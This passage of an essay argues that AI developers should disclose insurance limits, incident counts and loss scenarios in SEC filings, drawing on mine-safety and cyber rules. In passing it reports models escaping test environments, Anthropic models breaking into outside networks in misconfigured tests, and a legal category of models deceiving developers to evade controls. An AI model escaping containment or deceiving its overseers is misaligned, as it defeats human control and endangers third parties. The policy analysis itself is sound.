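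Any developer could follow BP's example in its next filing without a new law or an insurer's estimate of the risk. Smaller developers might find such a disclosure more uncomfortable than BP did, because it would show that they could not pay for a large accident.

### A disclosure in two lines

Large companies usually buy liability insurance in layers, known as a tower. The company pays the first part of a claim, called its retention. The primary insurer pays the next part, and other insurers pay in turn if the claim is larger. The table shows who would pay each part of an invented $20 billion claim against an invented developer, assuming no exclusion applies.

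| Part of the claim | Amount | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Retention | $50 million | Developer |
| Primary layer | $50 million | Insurer |
| First excess layer | $200 million | Insurers |
| Second excess layer | $250 million | Insurers |
| Everything above the tower | $19.45 billion | Developer |

Insurers pay $500 million, or 2.5 percent of the claim, and the developer pays $19.5 billion. Suppose also that the second excess layer excludes deaths and injuries caused by generative AI, and that the developer has $30 billion in cash and short-term investments. It could write:

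> Our liability insurance covers up to $500 million a year after we pay the first $50 million of each claim, but $250 million of that coverage excludes deaths and injuries caused by generative AI. We would pay all other losses ourselves, including at least $19.5 billion of a $20 billion claim. We hold $30 billion in cash and short-term investments.

In a typical general warning, a company says that its insurance may not cover all of its liabilities. Anthropic went further and doubted whether the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe, but its warning, as quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, contains no amounts. A general warning would be equally true of a developer with $50 million of cover and one with $5 billion.

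A reader can use the two lines to work out what the developer would pay on a claim of any size. On a $550 million claim for lost business, the developer would pay only its $50 million retention, or 9 percent. If the claim were for deaths, the exclusion would apply and raise that cost to $300 million. The exclusion would hardly matter in a catastrophe, because it would raise the developer's share of a $20 billion claim only from $19.5 billion to $19.75 billion.

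The developer can check every number against its policies and accounts before it files, so the legal risk is small. It would have to update the statement when its cover changed, which could happen at any renewal because insurers have so many exclusions ready to add. It should also say whether lawyers' fees count towards the limit, because if they do, a long case could use up much of the $500 million before any victim received money.

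### Would publishing the numbers help investors?

Managers may fear that publishing their insurance limit will attract claimants or encourage them to hold out for the full amount. This is plausible for a claim of a few hundred million dollars, where the two sides are bargaining mostly over the insurance. Plaintiffs can obtain the policies soon after they sue, so publication mainly helps those who are still deciding whether to sue or are negotiating beforehand. In a $20 billion case, plaintiffs would care much more about the developer's cash than its insurance limit, and the cash figure is already public.

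Three Mile Island provides a little evidence against the fear that disclosing insurance limits encourages larger claims. Claims and legal costs after the accident used up only about half of the site's liability insurance, though one accident cannot settle the question. The fear is better founded for extortion insurance, because some ransomware gangs have asked victims for details of their policies to set the ransom. A developer could reasonably publish the total limit of its liability policies and leave out the limit of its extortion insurance.

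Disclosing the insurance limit would be useful even if the insurance is too small to matter, because shareholders need to know how small it is and can't learn this from a warning that it "may be insufficient". The $500 million in the example would pay 5 percent of the roughly $10 billion of damage that the NotPetya cyberattack did in 2017, and about 0.003 percent of the $16 trillion that Trout cites as the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States. The limit does not measure danger, though, because it depends on what insurers are willing to sell as well as on what the model could do.

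Even a small policy can be informative if the insurer tested the system before selling it. According to the Wall Street Journal, insurers often base AI policies on simulations of how likely errors are, and developers use the policies to reassure investors and regulators. A developer that cites a policy for this purpose should disclose what the insurer tested, because a policy covering wrong answers to customers' questions is not evidence of whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid.

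The last objection, that investors gain nothing from pricing a loss that would also destroy the markets, applies only to the most extreme accidents. Insurance disclosures are worthless if AI kills everyone. thezvi remarked that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically in that case. But an accident far too small to threaten the financial system can still ruin a developer. A $100 billion loss would bankrupt most companies, yet it is less than a tenth of one percent of the value of world stock markets, which are worth more than $100 trillion.

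Shares and bonds would also perform differently after an accident of that kind. Suppose the invented developer has borrowed $15 billion, and a $20 billion claim leaves its business worthless. It has $30 billion to pay $15 billion of debt and the $19.5 billion of the claim that insurers do not cover. If lenders and victims rank equally, each receives

$30 billion ÷ $34.5 billion ≈ 87 cents

for every dollar still owed. With $5 billion of insurance, the developer would owe exactly $30 billion and could pay everyone in full. The shares would be worth nothing in both cases, so lenders and victims have more to gain from the extra insurance than shareholders do.

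## Whether accident scenarios and incident reports could carry over to AI developers

Shareholders who know an AI developer's insurance limit can work out who would pay for an accident of a given size. They still don't know what kind of accident the company is worried about, what it might cost or whether something similar has nearly happened. The company could tell them in a filing that describes a scenario, estimates the loss and lists past incidents. Older industries already produce all three, though mostly for regulators.

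| Part of the filing | Existing model | Who receives it now |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Worst-case release from a chemical plant | EPA, and visitors to its reading rooms |
| Loss estimate | Maximum probable loss of a rocket launch | FAA and the launch company |
| Incident record | Safety violations and deaths at a mine | Investors |

Only the mine records have to appear in securities filings. Researchers have compared mines before and after that requirement took effect, so there is some evidence on whether it changed anything.

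### Mine safety records in the 10-K

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. That July Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, a reform of financial regulation that included a section on mines added by Jay Rockefeller, a West Virginia senator. Section 1503 requires any company that reports to the SEC and operates an American mine to list serious safety violations, proposed penalties, legal actions and deaths in every 10-K and 10-Q. If an inspector issues an imminent danger order, the company must also file an 8-K within four business days.

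Very little of this information was new. The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had published inspection results, violations and injuries on its website since 2000, usually within a day of an inspection. But the agency's database is organised by mine, often listing them under the name of a subsidiary, and the average company covered by the rule owned about 24 mines. An investor would have had to identify a company's mines and add up their records.

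Congress wanted to make mines safer, so it set no materiality threshold for these disclosures. A company has to report a serious violation even if no investor would care about it. The SEC proposed that companies also explain some of the figures, but dropped most of these additions after companies objected to the work involved, according to the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure*. Companies therefore report counts for each mine in an exhibit attached to the filing.

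### Did the rule make mines safer?

Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Better equipment or stricter inspections would have helped both groups. The researchers therefore measured how much more the first group improved than the second once the rule applied, using data from 2002 to 2013. Their working paper, *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), gives these estimates of the difference:

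- Citations for safety violations fell by 11 percent per hour of inspection.
- Injuries fell by 13 percent. The researchers counted only those that killed or permanently disabled a miner or kept one off work for at least a week. At the average injury rate for these mines, the fall means about one fewer such injury a year for every 500 miners.
- Coal output per hour of work fell by 7.1 percent.

The third result is the cost of the first two. The researchers assumed a wage of $25 an hour, output of 4 tons an hour and a coal price of $50 a ton, so that labour costs come to

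$25 ÷ (4 × $50) = 12.5 percent of revenue.

A 7.1 percent loss of productivity then costs about 0.9 percent of revenue. Some summaries, including Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, mistakenly give 0.9 percent as the fall in productivity, understating it by a factor of about eight.

Minor violations, which companies do not have to report to investors, fell along with serious ones. This suggests that inspectors were not going easier on companies that had to report by recording their serious violations as minor, since minor violations would then have risen. Christensen and colleagues found that listed and private companies responded in the same way to a 2006 mine safety law, which Congress passed after a disaster similar to Upper Big Branch and which applied to every mine. That makes it less likely that the results are due to public anger after Upper Big Branch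 affecting listed companies more than private ones.

The most likely explanation is that investors paid attention to SEC filings but not to the mining agency's website. Before the rule, share prices hardly moved when the agency posted an imminent danger order, but afterwards they fell by an average of 0.7 percent over five trading days. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on injuries, because a difference that large would arise by chance up to one time in ten. Mutual funds also cut their holdings after these 8-Ks, and funds that advertise socially responsible investing cut them most.

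The study is good evidence that moving public data into a securities filing can change what companies do, but much weaker evidence that it can prevent catastrophes. Explosions like Upper Big Branch are too rare to measure a 13 percent change in their frequency, and Transocean's record before Deepwater Horizon showed that injury rates can fall while the risk of a disaster does not.

Another difference is that federal inspectors find the violations at mines. They visit every underground mine at least four times a year, so a company can't keep its count low by not looking. No agency inspects AI developers like this, so the developer that monitors its models most closely will probably report the most incidents. Incident counts should also be reported with a measure of activity. Suppose one developer reports 12 cases of a model leaving its test environment in 40 million hours of agent activity,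 and another reports 3 cases in 1 million hours. The second has fewer incidents but ten times the rate (3 per million hours against 0.3). The rates still depend on how many cases each company missed.

### The rule on cyber incidents

The SEC (2023) requires a company to file an 8-K, under Item 1.05, within four business days of deciding that a cyber incident is material. The filing must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business, according to SecureWorld's *New U.S. SEC Cybersecurity Rules Require Prompt Disclosures*. The Attorney General can authorise a delay for reasons of national security or public safety. Item 106 requires each 10-K to explain how the company manages cyber risk.

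The word "material" greatly narrows what companies must report. By May 2026, almost two and a half years after the rule took effect, only 29 companies had filed under Item 1.05, while 50 had reported incidents voluntarily under another item (Debevoise figures, relayed by ComplianceHub.Wiki, 2026). The United States has about 4,700 exchange-listed companies, according to A&O Shearman. Some early filers had used Item 1.05 for incidents that were not material, apparently to be on the safe side, until the SEC told companies in May 2024 to use the voluntary item for those (Greenberg Traurig, *SEC Cybersecurity Disclosure Trends*, 2025).

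Investors would learn little about near misses from an AI incident rule with the same threshold. A company worth a trillion dollars could have a model escape its test environment many times before any one escape was material. The cyber rule also covers only incidents that endanger the company's own systems or data. A developer might have to report that thieves had copied its model. But if the model broke into someone else's network, as Anthropic's did in misconfigured tests, the victim might have to report the break-in and the developer might not.

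Even this rule may not last. In April 2026 five trade associations, mostly of banks, asked the SEC to repeal or narrow both items. *Cybersecurity-Focused Regulation S-K Joint Trades Comment Letter* (Gharia, 2026) summarises their arguments that four days is too short, because companies must report while still fighting the attackers, and that descriptions under Item 106 have become nearly identical boilerplate. In late November the rule was still in force. Some commenters on the SEC's planned reform of Regulation S-K also wanted a general exemption for immaterial information, even where a rule specifically requires it, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC's Atkins Says No-Action Policy Shift Yields Few Proxy Season Disruptions*.

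The complaint about boilerplate is a good reason to prefer the mining model. A company with 3 violations and one with 300 can describe their risk management in the same words, but reporting the number of violations makes the difference hard to hide. However, the current SEC is unlikely to copy that model for AI on its own initiative. When it proposed to repeal its climate disclosure rules in May 2026, Atkins said that disclosure rules should "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior", as quoted in Mondaq's *SEC Proposes To Rescind The Climate-Related Disclosure Rules*. The purpose of the mining rule was to change behaviour. Mark Uyeda, another commissioner, added that Congress knows how to direct the SEC when it wants such rules. Congress did so for mines, and companies were already reporting under the statute before the SEC wrote its own rules.

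### What AI developers already report to others

A new rule could build on what frontier AI developers already write about catastrophic risk, which is a great deal. They publish a system card with most new models, describing how they tested the model for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour. Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which assess the danger from its models more generally.

Since January 2026, California has required some of this by law. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by helping with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without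 meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control.

The largest developers must publish a summary of their assessments of such risks when they release a new frontier model. They must also send California's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

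California's threshold is fixed at $1 billion, whereas materiality depends on the company. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic takes in that much revenue in less than six days. An accident could therefore be catastrophic under California law and still look small in the accounts of the company responsible.

The law defines an incident narrowly. Most categories require a death, an injury, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model that deceives its developer to get round controls also counts, but only outside tests designed to provoke this and only if the behaviour shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July would fall outside the definition if nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive the company. The law would then not cover the kind of event from which investors could learn the most.

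New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives large developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm. Officials in Sacramento, Albany and Brussels could therefore learn of the same accident within about two weeks, while shareholders would hear of it only if the company judged it material or chose to tell them.

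| Document | Who receives it | What a 10-K could use |
|---|---|---|
| System card | Public | Dangerous abilities found in tests, safeguards added |
| Risk report | Public, sometimes with passages removed | The company's overall judgment and its main doubts |
| Assessment of a new model (California) | Public, in summary | Risks assessed, part played by outside testers |
| Assessment of internal use (California) | State officials | Date of the latest assessment |
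| Incident report | State or EU officials | Number and type of incidents, whether fixed |

California exempts the incident reports from public records requests, but this restricts only officials. A developer could still state in its 10-K how many reports it had filed, much as a chemical company is free to publish its own worst-case scenarios. A developer that had filed none could say so, which would be useful if the developer also described the near misses that the law does not cover.

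Summarising system cards in the 10-K would be more useful than linking to them. The cards can run to hundreds of pages, and each covers only one model or a small family of models, while shareholders own the whole company. The mining study suggests that collecting scattered public records in one familiar place can matter even when it adds no new facts. A company that summarised its system cards would also have to avoid sounding more confident in its 10-K than in the cards, since investors could compare the two.

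### Asking insurers to estimate the loss

None of these documents puts a price on an accident. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose that the federal government ask insurers to do so, as it already does for terrorism. After the attacks of September 2001 Congress created a programme under which the government shares the largest terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016 the Treasury has collected data from insurers through an annual "data call", which now includes an invented attack:

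1. The Treasury's insurance office publishes a detailed scenario. In 2026, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. The office gives the exact coordinates of the crash.
2. Each insurer estimates its losses and how much of them the government would pay. Participation is compulsory except for the smallest insurers, and at least 90 percent respond.
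3. An outside organisation combines the answers, so that the Treasury sees totals without individual companies' figures.

In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion, about fifteen times what the American nuclear industry would owe for a single incident. The programme costs the government $4 million to $7 million a year. More than 700 insurers took part in 2017, compared with 57 underwriting firms in a similar exercise at Lloyd's of London in 2023.

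An AI version could help investors compare developers, because every developer could use the same scenario. Each company could report the official loss estimate and how much of that loss its insurance and cash would cover. It would not have to choose the scenario or defend the estimate.

The exercise would be harder to run for AI, though. An insurer that knows where a plane crashes can look up which of the buildings it covers are nearby. CSIS points out that insurers can't see which AI models their customers use, so they can't look up which customers a faulty model would affect. Developers would have to tell the Treasury roughly how many customers they have in each industry.

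A second difficulty is that an insurer's losses depend on what its policies cover. If most insurers excluded AI, their estimated losses from an AI disaster would fall towards zero, even though the harm would be the same. The Treasury would have to ask for the total harm and the insured part separately. Otherwise, the risk would appear smaller as insurers covered less of it.

Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that AI catastrophes could be global and set off others, which would make them much harder to estimate than a bomb in one city. But they argue that many of the consequences would be familiar even if the cause was new. A cyberattack closes the same hospitals whether or not the attackers used AI. That seems right for the kinds of accident a developer might survive. They also argue that underwriters' discipline would calm exaggerated fears. This is less convincing, because the terrorism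 exercise estimates how much an attack would cost, not how likely it is, and a very expensive scenario could just as easily increase alarm.

### A scenario with invented numbers

A developer does not need to wait for the Treasury. For example, the invented developer with $500 million of liability insurance, a $50 million retention and $30 billion in cash could describe the following accident, in which every number is also invented.

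Criminals use stolen customer accounts to get past the developer's identity checks. They direct its AI agent to break into a company that supplies record-keeping software to hospitals, and the attack locks the records of every hospital that uses the software. The hospitals cancel operations and turn away ambulances until they can restore the records.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals affected | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
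| Days without records | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Cost per hospital per day | $1 million | $1.5 million | $2 million |
| Total loss | $0.5 billion | $6 billion | $40 billion |
| Developer's share in court | None | 10% | 50% |
| Claims against the developer | None | $0.6 billion | $20 billion |
| Developer pays after insurance | None | $0.1 billion | $19.5 billion |

The highest total loss is 80 times the lowest because the number of hospitals varies by a factor of 10, the length of the outage by a factor of 4 and the daily cost by a factor of 2. An investor who wanted to narrow the range should start by asking how many hospitals depend on one supplier. For shareholders, the share of the loss that a court would assign to the developer matters just as much, and engineering analysis cannot settle it. The last column assumes the worst value for every input, so it is an extreme case rather than a forecast.

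The developer should also say what it left out. The table includes only the hospitals' costs, but patients might die, and half of this developer's insurance excludes deaths caused by generative AI. The table also omits fines, legal fees and lost sales. If the agent had been earning $1 billion a month and regulators took it off the market for six months, the developer would lose $6 billion of revenue, ten times the middle estimate of the claims against it. Boeing's experience with the 737 MAX suggests that lost sales could easily be the largest cost.

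In a 10-K, all this could take one paragraph:

> In one scenario we assessed, criminals with stolen accounts use our agent to attack a hospital software supplier, and 100 to 1,000 hospitals lose access to their records for 5 to 20 days. We estimate the hospitals' losses at $0.5 billion to $40 billion. Courts have not settled how much of this we would owe. If we owed half of the highest figure, insurers would pay $0.5 billion and we would pay $19.5 billion. These figures exclude deaths and injuries, fines, legal fees and lost sales. We have not estimated how likely the scenario is.

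### Which parts survive the objections

Developers could estimate the loss from this kind of accident even though it has never happened. Hospitals have lost their records to ordinary criminals many times, so a developer could base the cost per day on those cases. Developers would have a stronger objection to publishing a probability, because they have no comparable record of how often an AI agent would make such an attack succeed. For now, they should leave the probability out and say so, as the example does.

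CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, modelled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and air traffic controllers use that system to report mistakes and near misses confidentially, and usually avoid a penalty for unintentional ones. CSIS considers the database its cheapest recommendation and the one the others depend on. The database would eventually help insurers price AI risk, but that might take years, since cyber insurance took about two decades to mature.

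A figure of "$6 billion" on its own would also look more precise than it is, and journalists would quote it as a prediction. Publishing the range and the inputs mostly solves this, because readers can replace any number they doubt. But a developer could still pick a mild accident, estimate it carefully and leave the impression that nothing worse could happen. The EPA limits this choice for chemical plants by fixing the main assumptions for their worst case. A scenario that a company chooses for itself is still better than a sentence about "material adverse effects", but investors should not use it to compare companies. Comparisons require a common scenario, which is the best argument for the Treasury exercise.

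Disclosure could also help attackers, as the trade associations argue about cyber filings. That argument is strong while an attack is under way or a weakness remains open. It is much weaker for the hospital scenario, which doesn't include instructions for stealing an account or directing the agent. Incident reports need more care, so a developer could report the number of incidents each year, describe those it has fixed and withhold details of the rest. An annual table would also avoid the four-day deadline, which is what companies dislike most about the cyber rule.

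The last objection is that investors might sue over an estimate that turned out too low. A developer that published an estimate of $6 billion when its internal estimate was $60 billion would repeat BP's mistake over the Macondo flow rate. An honest range, published with its assumptions, is much safer, and the safe harbour for forecasts would probably also protect it in a 10-K.

The safe harbour does not cover a count of past incidents, because that is a statement of fact. A company can check the count before filing but may later discover that it missed an incident. Lawmakers could allow for honest mistakes. The SEC made a similar allowance for mining companies, which can file a mine safety 8-K late without losing the right to use Form S-3, a short form for selling more securities quickly.

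Incident counts would suit AI developers better than loss estimates. They require no forecast, developers already collect much of the information for regulators, and the mining study provides evidence that such a record can change behaviour. But a developer can lower its count by looking less carefully for incidents. Investors could safely treat a low count as good news only if someone outside the company checked how it finds and counts incidents, as federal inspectors do for mines.
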